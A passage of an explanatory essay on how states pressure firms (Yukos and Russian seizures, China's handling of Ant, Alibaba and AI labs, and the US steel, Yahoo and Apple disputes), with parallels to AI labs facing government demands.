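Yukos's one success in those weeks came in Houston, Texas, where it filed for bankruptcy and a judge temporarily barred Gazprom and its Western banks from taking part in the auction. The banks withdrew their financing, and Gazprom's subsidiary attended without bidding. Russia used a different buyer, and Rosneft later got $6 billion from China as an advance on future oil deliveries. Going to a foreign court changed who received the asset but did not save it for Yukos's owners.

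A Moscow court sentenced Khodorkovsky to nine years in prison in 2005, and a second conviction kept him there until Putin pardoned him in December 2013. Rosneft bought most of Yukos's remaining assets in 2007.

### Why the other owners stood aside

Putin avoided attacking all the oligarchs at once because together they could have caused an economic crisis. He never had to, because the state prosecuted one owner at a time and presented each as an exception. At the height of the Yukos case, he said that if "five, seven or ten people" had broken the law, others had not necessarily done the same.

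Nearly all the oligarchs were open to similar charges, because the privatisation laws of the 1990s were confused, sales had often favoured insiders, and almost everyone had evaded taxes. Prosecutors could have brought the same case against hundreds of companies, so an owner's safety depended on not being chosen. This gave him a reason to distance himself from anyone who was. The government could also put milder pressure on oil producers, who needed state licences and had to use the state's pipelines because it refused to allow private ones.

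An owner could also profit from another's fall. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, Sibneft's managers called off a merger that would have put Yukos in charge. Rosneft, which had lost several disputes to Yukos, later took over Yukos's oil fields. A tycoon who defended the victim risked being next, and one who cooperated with the Kremlin might gain some of the assets.

The courts could have broken this pattern, but they mostly sided with the prosecutors. Investigators searched the offices of Yukos's defence lawyers and summoned some of them for questioning. The state controlled the main television channels, so criticism of the case reached only the audiences of a few newspapers, websites and radio stations.

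Rival AI labs would face a weaker version of the same incentives. When a lab loses a government contract over a usage restriction, its competitors can take over the work, so they gain in the short run by staying silent, even if the government may later use the precedent against them.

### The commitment problem

Tompson argues that the bargain of 2000 could never have lasted because of a commitment problem, meaning that neither side could bind itself to keep its promise. Putin's promise was not believable because no court, parliament or newspaper could punish him for breaking it. The owners had less reason to believe him as he consolidated his power.

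Owners could not credibly promise to stay out of politics. Their profits depended on taxes, licences and customs rules, and an owner who stopped lobbying would have left those decisions to rivals who kept lobbying. Owners had also spent years placing allies in ministries and parliament. Many officials depended on payments from business and would have punished a company that stopped paying. Putin could dismiss individual officials but could not stop the rest from preying on companies, so even a sincere promise from him to leave companies alone would not have bound the state.

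Several of the charges against Yukos's shareholders concerned disputes that the company had already settled with the state, including one over the privatisation of a fertiliser maker. Prosecutors did not claim that anyone had obtained the settlements by bribery. Tompson compares the owners' position to that of sixteenth-century Russian cavalrymen, who held land from the tsar only as long as they served him.

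A simple calculation shows what such insecurity does to loyalty. Suppose an owner's company is worth 100 and open political activity would bring gains worth 10. If the state would seize the company with a 30% chance if he is active and a 5% chance if he is quiet, activity costs him an extra 25 in expected losses, and he stays quiet. If the state starts seizing the companies of quiet owners too, and their risk rises to 25%, activity costs him only 5 more, and he has reason to fight. In general:

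expected cost of defiance = value at stake × (risk if defiant − risk if loyal)

The same correction applies to an AI lab deciding whether to give up a safety limit to avoid a penalty. The lab should count only the part of the risk that compliance would remove.

Owners who cannot enforce their rights against the state at home can sometimes do so through a foreign tribunal, though slowly. Yukos's main shareholders won a $50 billion award against Russia in The Hague in 2014, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025. Russia has not paid, and the shareholders are still looking for Russian state property abroad that they can seize.

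### What it cost the state

By Tompson's figures, 2003 was the first year since the Soviet collapse in which more private capital entered Russia than left. In 2004 about $9 billion more left than entered. Oil output growth fell from around 11% in 2003 to under 3% in 2005. The attack on Yukos explains only part of this slowdown, because the government had also raised oil taxes and the easy gains from repairing old Soviet wells were running out.

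Investors returned quickly. The economy grew by more than 6% a year until 2008 as oil prices rose, and Russia received more than $40 billion in net private capital in 2006. That July Rosneft, whose main producer was Yuganskneftegaz, sold shares worth more than $10 billion in London and Moscow, and BP was among the buyers. Other oil companies paid more tax, and Lukoil boasted that it had stopped using legal methods to reduce its bill.

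Russia's losses from projects that nobody started are harder to estimate. *Raiding in Russia's Wartime Economy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes forced takeovers that courts made look legal as one of the biggest obstacles to investment for more than two decades. The government could bear these losses because its main source of income was underground oil and gas. A state that seized an AI lab would depend much more on people who could resign.

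### Disputed motives

Khodorkovsky has said that four or five people wanted to take over a successful oil company and used politics as a pretext. Igor Sechin, then a Kremlin aide and widely thought to be the campaign's organiser, became chairman of Rosneft in July 2004, five months before it acquired Yuganskneftegaz. Tompson puts more weight on authority, arguing that the campaign may have started as a way to discipline one man but became a way to redefine what the Kremlin could demand of all big business.

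Yorke (2014), in *State-led coercive takeovers in Putin's Russia*, rejects greed as the main explanation for the takeover of Yukos, Khodorkovsky's oil company. He argues that the leadership wanted economic development but put sovereignty first whenever it saw a threat to it. Khodorkovsky had little chance of winning an election. In a poll at the end of 2003, 61% of Russians named Putin person of the year, while Khodorkovsky appeared only among the anti-heroes. Yorke thinks the leadership objected mainly to Yukos's hold over parliament and its private pipeline diplomacy with China. Prosecutors brought new charges in 2007, when Khodorkovsky had already lost the company, and Yorke argues that officials who only wanted the oil had no reason to do this. But the buyers of its assets had a motive, since a free Khodorkovsky could have challenged their ownership more effectively.

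Yorke's better evidence comes from comparing Yukos with other oil companies. He describes a takeover as a bargaining game. The state first offers the owner a way out, which is to sell and give up politics, and seizes everything only if he refuses. Owners who accepted did far better:

| Company | What the owner did | What followed for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky stayed and fought | He lost the company and spent ten years in prison |
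| Sibneft | Roman Abramovich sold to Gazprom in 2005 | Gazprom paid $13 billion |
| Russneft | Mikhail Gutseriev agreed to sell in 2007 and fled to London | He received about $3 billion, and regained the company in 2010 |
| Bashneft | Ural Rakhimov sold control to the conglomerate Sistema in 2009 | His father, the regional president, resigned on good terms in 2010 |

Sistema and the buyer of Russneft were private companies, which does not fit well with the view that officials attacked businesses to take them for themselves. Yorke also thinks the courts had some influence. In 2008 Russia's highest commercial court stopped the tax service from using a civil-code article to confiscate shares in such cases, which made a negotiated sale more attractive to the state.

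Yorke finished his thesis in April 2014. Parliament abolished the commercial court that summer, and in September investigators put Sistema's owner, Vladimir Yevtushenkov, under house arrest. Within weeks a court took the oil company Bashneft from Sistema and gave it to the state. Rosneft bought Bashneft in 2016 for about $5 billion and then sued Sistema for damages, which cost Sistema another 100 billion roubles. Yevtushenkov had bought Bashneft with the Kremlin's consent and had not challenged Putin, so the deals Yorke describes seem to have bound the owner far more than the state.

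Some scholars doubt that the state itself gained control and argue that one set of private interests replaced another. The political scientist Daniel Treisman coined the term "silovarchs" for the security-service veterans who came to run the largest companies, and others describe Putin as an arbiter who survives by balancing rival factions. *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, notes that Putin's circle had played little part in the privatisations of the 1990s and built its wealth from state resources and from assets that had belonged to Yukos, Gusinsky and Berezovsky. The prosecution of the economy minister, Alexei Ulyukayev, suggests how strong the insiders became. Police arrested him in November 2016 as he collected a case containing $2 million from Sechin, who had accused him of demanding a bribe for approving Rosneft's purchase of Bashneft.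 A court sentenced him to eight years.

But the insiders' property is no more secure in law than Khodorkovsky's was. OSW concludes that their rights depend on the leader's decisions, with no guarantee from courts. They have great influence while they keep his favour, but their position gives them no power to refuse him.

### Seizures since 2022

In September 2023 Putin again assured business that privatisation would not be reversed, a promise he had reportedly first made in 2000. In June 2024 he told an economic forum that prosecutors could step in wherever they decided that someone had stolen an asset, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The vampire state* (2024). In October 2024 the Constitutional Court removed the time limit for confiscating property on anti-corruption grounds.

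*Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports the law firm NSP's latest totals for the resulting cases. The state seized private assets worth 3.1 trillion roubles (about $37 billion) in 2025 and another 980 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The value fell because many of the largest targets had already been seized. The number of anti-corruption suits rose from 13 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 and 54 by August 2026, and the suits increasingly target former officials of modest means and their associates.

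Estimates of the whole campaign's size depend on what they include. Prosecutors told Putin in March 2026 that their suits had brought the state more than 4 trillion roubles. The research centre Cedar counted claims worth 4.99 trillion roubles between 2022 and late 2025, according to IOS's *From Original Sin to War Expropriation* (2026). More recent reports put the value of the affected companies above 7 trillion roubles, or about $84 billion.

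The early targets were mostly owners who had criticised the war, lived abroad or held a second passport, or whose companies the state called strategic. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that lawyers at NSP had begun advising clients to give up foreign citizenship, overseas property and links to companies in "unfriendly" countries, and to transfer shares to partners closer to the state. HSBC could refuse the British government in 2008 because it earned its money elsewhere. In wartime Russia, a foreign business gives prosecutors a reason to act against its owner, and an owner who follows the lawyers' advice loses that outside option.

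Loyalty has since become a poor defence too. Vadim Moshkovich, who founded the farming group Rusagro, attended a meeting with Putin in the Kremlin on the day of the invasion. In June 2026 the authorities confiscated assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion) from him, apparently the largest seizure of the campaign (The Moscow Times, *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet*, 2026). He is in jail and faces up to 15 years. Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mine owner whom Putin had decorated, lost his company in 2025.

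By the earlier calculation, seizures from loyal owners should weaken the reason to stay loyal. Owners have not visibly revolted, because one who resists alone still does worse than one who keeps quiet, and they are even less able to act together than in 2003. NV's *No one is safe* recounts reports that emerged in October 2026 that the richest had instead "voluntarily" given the budget hundreds of billions of roubles. A new decree also lets the state take temporary control of refineries and communications systems whose owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones.

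The state resells some of what it takes. In Cedar's data, more than 90% of the resold assets went to state corporations and Putin's circle, above all the Rotenberg and Kovalchuk families, which supports the view that insiders benefit most. In January 2026, a company linked to Arkady Rotenberg bought Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, for about half the original asking price. Attempts to sell Strukov's gold company failed. The sales are officially meant to raise revenue, but a buyer who fears that the state may take the asset again will not pay the full price.

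Foreign companies have also withdrawn on a large scale. The Russian assets of companies from "unfriendly" countries fell from $481 billion at the start of 2022 to $244 billion four years later, according to IntelliNews' *Former foreign companies in Russia lag economy despite ownership transfers*. Revenue at 92 former subsidiaries that passed to new owners was the same in roubles in 2025 as in 2021, although prices had risen by more than a third, and their combined profit was 20% lower.

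Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state seizes assets worth over €25bn from privately owned companies* (2025) found that prosecutors had also started to seize patents, mainly for military inventions, because this was easier for the defence ministry than paying to use them. This is the closest parallel to a government taking an AI model without a lab's consent, but a patent describes an invention completely, while a model needs engineers to run and improve it.

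### Yandex and Nebius

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is an example of what an owner can take out of the country when the business depends on skill. Arkady Volozh co-founded it in 1997. It became Russia's leading search engine and also offered taxis and deliveries and built its own AI models. Its Dutch parent company sold shares in New York.

The Kremlin gained a hold on Yandex in stages. In 2009 the company gave the state bank Sberbank a "golden share" that let it block the sale of a large stake. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed a law to limit foreign ownership of major internet companies, and Yandex's share price dropped sharply. As with the oligarchs, the threat of a law was enough. Yandex agreed to set up a foundation that could veto large share purchases and transfers of key technology, and the proposal was dropped.

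After Russia invaded Ukraine, many engineers left Yandex and trading in its shares stopped in New York. The European Union sanctioned Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, in June 2022, partly because the company's search results favoured state media, and he resigned. Yandex sold its news service to a state-controlled rival. In August 2023 Volozh, by then living in Israel, called the invasion "barbaric".

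Yandex's Dutch parent sold the whole Russian business in July 2024 to a group of Yandex managers and Russian investors for 475 billion roubles (about $5.4 billion), paid partly in the parent's own shares. Russian rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least 50%. The company's market value had peaked at about $30 billion in 2021. The buyers got around 95% of its revenue, along with the search engine, brand, user data and Russian-language AI models.

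Volozh's side kept the cash, a data centre in Finland, several small technology businesses and about 1,300 staff. The parent company renamed itself Nebius, moved into renting out computing power for AI, and returned to the New York stock market in October 2024. The chip maker Nvidia invested that December. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius, which investors soon valued at more than $20 billion.

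Volozh did much better than Oleg Tinkov, a banker who condemned the war in 2022 and, by his own estimate, sold his stake in the bank for 3% of its value. Both had to sell, but Volozh already had engineers and a data centre outside Russia and could build a new company with them. Neither could keep any say over the business he left behind. Yandex's search results, user data and models are now subject only to Russian law, and Volozh, like Gusinsky with NTV, has no influence over how the state uses them.

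## China's treatment of Ant Group, Alibaba and its AI companies

China's government disciplined its largest technology companies without taking them from their owners. Alibaba runs some of the country's biggest shopping sites, and its affiliate Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. Between 2020 and 2023, regulators stopped Ant's share sale and fined both companies, and their founder, Jack Ma, gave up control of Ant. The Communist Party wanted the growth and jobs that both companies brought, and neither would have been worth much without its engineers.

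### The halted share sale

On 24 October 2020 Ma spoke at a financial conference in Shanghai with senior officials in the audience. In the speech, which the technology blog Interconnected translated into English, he complained that Chinese banks lent like pawnshops and compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to an old people's club.

Ant expected to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. It was raising about $35 billion at a valuation of more than $300 billion, in what would have been the largest initial public offering to date. On 2 November the central bank and three other agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020). The same day, regulators published draft rules for online lenders. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next evening. It explained in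 its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* that Ant might no longer qualify because of the summons and the change in regulation, both of which were regulators' own actions from the previous day.

The draft rules affected the core of Ant's business. By mid-2020 it had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. Banks supplied most of the rest and bore the losses from defaults, while Ant collected fees. Under the draft, an online lender would have to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Chen and Frost (2020), in *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*, reported that officials had also warned the company to expect tighter limits on its capital.

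The rules addressed a real risk, and regulators had been tightening supervision of financial groups before Ma spoke, so the speech cannot be the whole explanation. But the securities regulator had cleared the share sale only days before the speech. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally ordered the suspension.

Alibaba owned about a third of Ant. Alibaba's shares lost about 8% of their value, or nearly $70 billion, in New York on 3 November and fell in Hong Kong the next day, according to Manila Bulletin's *Ant Group's shock IPO suspension hammers Alibaba shares* (2020). Ma did not appear in public again until January.

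### Fines and Ma's loss of control

On 24 December 2020 the competition authority raided Alibaba. It accused the company of forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba's sites and those of its rivals. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), which Alibaba Group reported as 4% of its annual revenue in China. The law allowed a fine of up to 10%.

Alibaba did not contest the case. It received the formal objections only four days before the fine and waived its rights to comment, defend itself and ask for a hearing (Wolters Kluwer, *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*). It publicly accepted the penalty the day it was fined (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). It also had to confirm its compliance for three years (Slaughter and May, *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine*). Alibaba's shares rose by more than 6% on the next trading day because investors had feared worse.

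That same day, Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. It moved its consumer loans into a newly licensed lender. Ant holds half of the lender's shares, and a company owned by the city of Hangzhou later bought a tenth. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's voting rights would fall from more than 50% to about 6%. This also delayed any new share sale, because Chinese rules make a company wait after a change of control before it can list on a stock market.

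In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million) for breaking rules that included those on consumer protection and money laundering, but said the company had fixed most of its problems. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation. Alibaba's market value had fallen from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later.

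The two fines totaled less than $4 billion. Between the planned sale and the buyback, the value of Alibaba's one-third stake in Ant fell by about $79 billion, 28 times the antitrust fine. Covid lockdowns and new competitors caused part of the fall in both companies' value, but officials did far more damage by changing investors' expectations than by fining the companies.

### Control without ownership

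Ant needs licences to lend, process payments and sell investment funds. A regulator can make much of the company's property useless by changing the terms of a licence, without taking any of it. The competition authority had a similar advantage over Alibaba. China has had an antitrust law since 2008, but regulators tolerated exclusive deals with merchants for years before punishing one. As with Russian tax law, a company's safety depended partly on whether officials chose to enforce the rules.

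The government also used data rules to put pressure on companies. The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, although China's internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the regulator opened a security review, and then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan in July. Since 2022, a platform that holds data on more than a million users has needed a security review before listing abroad.

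Special management shares, often called golden shares, let Chinese officials influence a company from within. A state fund buys about 1% of a subsidiary that holds important licences and gets far more rights than a stake that size would normally carry. In April 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator paid 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The fund could appoint one of three directors, with a say over strategy, investment and content. In January 2023 a similar fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. By contrast, the US government got no board seat when it bought roughly 10% of Intel in 2025.

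The state can also stop a founder from leaving. In February 2023 anti-corruption authorities reportedly detained Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged many of China's technology mergers, in connection with an investigation involving a former colleague. He was not released until 2025. An owner who can't travel can't easily fall back on foreign assets when bargaining with the state. HSBC's foreign business helped it refuse the British government in 2008, but Britain had no comparable power over its executives.

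### Why the campaign eased

The campaign also hurt the state. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, Alibaba shed nearly 20,000 jobs in 2022, and the economy grew by only 3% that year. By June 2023, urban youth unemployment was above 20%. Lockdowns and a property slump hit at the same time, so it is unclear how much of this the campaign caused.

In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the "rectification" of the platforms soon, and Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose more than 20% in a day. In December the leadership called on platform companies to help create jobs and compete abroad. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China that October, and ChatGPT appeared in November. The companies that officials had been punishing were now among the few in China with the money, data and engineers to build competing AI.

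Ma spoke to Ant's staff about the opportunities of AI in December 2024, which Fortune (2024) called a rare appearance. On 17 February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek. A week later Alibaba announced it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI over three years.

One reading is that the firms' structural power won in the end. Another is that the firms got relief only once they had accepted the state's terms. The order of events helps to separate them:

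| Date | What officials eased | What the companies had already given up |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Promise to end the campaign soon | Alibaba had paid its fine and Ant was restructuring |
| July 2023 | Ant's main case closed with a fine | Ma had given up control of Ant |
| August 2024 | End of Alibaba's supervision | Alibaba had completed three years of compliance reports |
| February 2025 | Ma's return to a public meeting with Xi | All of the above |

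The first step fits the structural reading best, because Liu spoke to the whole market after share prices had collapsed, and Ma had not yet given up control of Ant. The later steps concerned particular companies and all followed concessions. The industry's importance probably limited how long the campaign lasted, but it did not let Ant or Alibaba choose the terms. Ma did not regain control of Ant, and Alibaba did not get back its exclusive deals. It would be better evidence of a firm's own power if regulators gave ground while the firm was still defying them, and the campaign offers no clear example of this.

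A law to promote the private economy, which took effect in May 2025, promises private firms equal treatment. But the party controls the courts that would have to enforce it against the state, so the state still cannot credibly commit to keeping that promise.

### Registration, sales abroad and travel

China now applies the same methods to companies that build AI models, often before any dispute arises. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under technical guidance from 2024, a developer must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model must also answer at least 95% of a sample of harmless questions, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything. Forbidden subjects include discrimination,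 fraud and challenges to the political system. The state is demanding that labs add limits, the opposite of what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic.

In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

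The draft controls that followed on 16 October were narrower. They cover 23 AI technologies and apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad. They do not apply when foreign customers use a model over the internet, and they exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One reason the ministry gave was the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Companies may have argued for the exemptions in private, but the state also had its own reason to keep foreign customers, who were turning to cheap Chinese models.

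Companies had to register certain transfers at once, before the rules were final. Within a week, the state had approved global use of models from DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The founder of an AI start-up told the same outlet that smaller firms had held back abroad because they had to guess where the limits were.

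The state also now requires top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources. Some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg reported in September that some executives' spouses and children need approval as well, though Newtalk (2026), whose article summarised that report, said this was not a blanket ban. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can also stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The internet regulator has tried to reassure ordinary travellers,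 according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

Moving abroad did not put Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, out of China's reach. It had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, in a one-sentence statement quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the purchase. The law firm O'Melveny concluded that a foreign address does not exempt a company if its core technology, founders or research base have links to mainland China. Officials reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition* (2026). Meta sells billions of dollars' worth of advertising to Chinese companies each year, which gave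 it a reason to comply.

A Chinese founder who wanted to start again abroad, as Arkady Volozh did with Nebius, would have to move people and technology out before officials considered them important. Turning to a foreign court, as Yukos did in Houston, has also become harder. According to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime*, rules in force since July require a company that invests abroad to meet China's secrecy, data and export requirements before giving evidence to foreign judicial bodies.

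### The absence of public refusals

No Chinese AI lab is widely known to have publicly refused a demand from the security agencies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai did not respond when Reuters asked about the July meetings. This silence is weak evidence of what happens in private, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it. A lab that refused a demand could therefore break the law by saying so publicly.

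Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has privately refused a government demand. If only 5% of such refusals would become public in China, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 29%. If 60% would become public, as might be true in a country with a freer press and courts, hearing nothing lowers it to about 15%. These numbers are illustrative, but this difference is why silence about an American lab would be much more informative than silence about a Chinese one.

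The silence does show that Chinese labs are not using publicity as a bargaining tool. A lab that refuses in private can't rally customers, rival labs or foreign governments to its side, and officials can press it again without embarrassment. It may still get its way by pleading technical difficulty. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent faults and went back to training on American chips from Nvidia. The officials' request was industrial policy rather than a security demand, but a lab could use a similar excuse to resist a security demand.

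A government doesn't need to demand a model from a lab if it can download it. DeepSeek publishes the files of its main models under a licence that allows almost any use, so the Chinese army can run them without asking, and DeepSeek can't cut it off. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology.

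## American firms that resisted security demands before AI: steel, Yahoo and Apple

An American company that refuses a security demand can fight it in court. How much this helps depends on the company's chance of winning and on what it loses while it waits. Both mattered in the disputes involving steel makers in 1952, Yahoo in 2008 and Apple in 2016. These disputes are also relevant to the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

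### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the US government was controlling wages and prices. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise, and the companies would grant one only if they could charge more for steel. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, whose proposals suited the union but not the companies. According to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the union gave notice of a nationwide strike starting at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The executives stayed on and ran the mills for the government.

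The companies obeyed the order and sued the same night. Truman had not relied on any statute. Holmes Baldridge, the government's lawyer, told Judge David Pine that the president had acted on inherent executive power and that courts could not control that power in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Pine ruled against the government three weeks after the seizure. The Supreme Court let Sawyer keep the mills while it considered the case, but barred him from changing wages. Pay talks at the White House had reportedly been close to a deal, but they broke down once the companies no longer had to fear a government-imposed raise.

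On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Truman or his predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt, had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote that undefined presidential powers had practical advantages as well as grave dangers, as anyone who had advised a president in anxious times would know. He proposed judging a president's action by what Congress had said about it. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises his three categories:

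- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain.
- If the action goes against what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category of presidential power. Congress had passed laws for such disputes, and in 1947 it had rejected a general power to seize plants. It had instead given the president the option of an order sending strikers back to work for 80 days. Truman had vetoed the law containing that option, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, and he did not want to use it against a union that had already postponed its strike for months at his request. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also let the government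 requisition property at the time, but government lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

Truman returned the mills the same day and the workers walked out. The strike lasted 53 days, and the settlement let the companies raise the price of steel by $5.20 a ton, well above what the price controllers were first willing to allow. The ruling had removed the threat of seizure, and the army could not get that much steel from anyone else, so the companies got better terms than they could have before the seizure.

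The steel companies could also withstand the wait for a court ruling. The government held their mills for eight weeks, kept the same managers and customers, and returned the mills in working order.

### Yahoo's secret case

The steel companies argued their case in newspapers and on television, but Yahoo could not tell its customers that its case existed. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let intelligence officials direct American internet companies to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received such directives that autumn and refused to comply. The government took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

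Yahoo argued that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In April 2008 the judge ordered Yahoo to comply and would not let it wait until an appeal was decided. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week until Yahoo obeyed.

| Week of refusal | Daily fine | Total owed by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
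| 4 | $2 million | $26 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.2 billion |

Yahoo gave in during May 2008. The appeal court ruled on 22 August, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014). By then the fine would have passed $28 billion, compared with Yahoo's 2008 revenue of about $7.2 billion. Even if Yahoo had been 90% sure of winning and having the fine cancelled, its expected loss from holding out would have been $2.8 billion. When a fine grows this fast, the merits of the case hardly affect the decision to comply.

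The appeal court upheld the directives. It accepted that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its users, but held that this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance did not need a warrant. The judges had read classified procedures that Yahoo's lawyers were not allowed to see.

The public learned of the case in stages. In January 2009 the court published a censored opinion that omitted Yahoo's name. The press identified Yahoo in June 2013, a week after the first reports on PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*. The threatened fine became public only in September 2014, when the government released about 1,500 pages that Yahoo had fought for, and the company's general counsel called the release "an important win for transparency", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government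 threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

After defeating Yahoo, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Collection from Google and Facebook began in 2009, according to a slide that Snowden leaked. The documents may not have been what persuaded those companies, but the companies saw a precedent against them without having had any chance to support Yahoo during its case.

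No other company could supply the mail in Yahoo's accounts, but the government could get data without going through Yahoo. The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that American and British agencies were copying data from the private cables that linked Yahoo's and Google's data centres abroad. A firm can overestimate its bargaining power if it doesn't know what the state can take without the firm's cooperation.

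Yahoo's resistance to classified demands stayed secret for more than five years. A lack of reported refusals by an American AI lab is good evidence that it has not refused demands made through contracts or in open court. For classified orders, it is only slightly better evidence than a lack of reported refusals by a Chinese lab.

### Apple's refusal to write software for the FBI

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 the Justice Department asked a magistrate judge to order Apple to help, and the judge did so the same day, according to EPIC, a privacy research group. The order required Apple to write a special version of the phone's software that would let the FBI try passcodes by computer,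 without limit or delay.

The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Since then, judges have asked how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavily the order would burden it and whether the government needs its help. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers up to four weeks.

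Apple had already given investigators the older backups of Farook's phone that it held on its servers, but it refused to write new software. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the demand "an unprecedented step" that threatened its customers' security. The company's lawyers argued that the order was unlawful, would weaken every iPhone and would set a precedent for later cases. They also claimed that code is speech, so an order to write it violated the First Amendment.

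The Intercept said in *Apple Slams Order to Hack a Killer's iPhone, Inflaming Encryption Debate* (2016) that Apple's open letter had widened the debate over encryption as never before. But the government had wanted publicity too. The New York Times reported that Apple had asked for the application to be filed under seal and that officials had made it public. The government could expect sympathy in a terrorism case. In a Pew poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

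Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon filed briefs supporting Apple. Russia's tycoons had stood aside when the state went after Yukos, partly because a rival could profit from its fall. Apple's competitors could not take over its business by writing the software, and they could expect similar orders if Apple lost.

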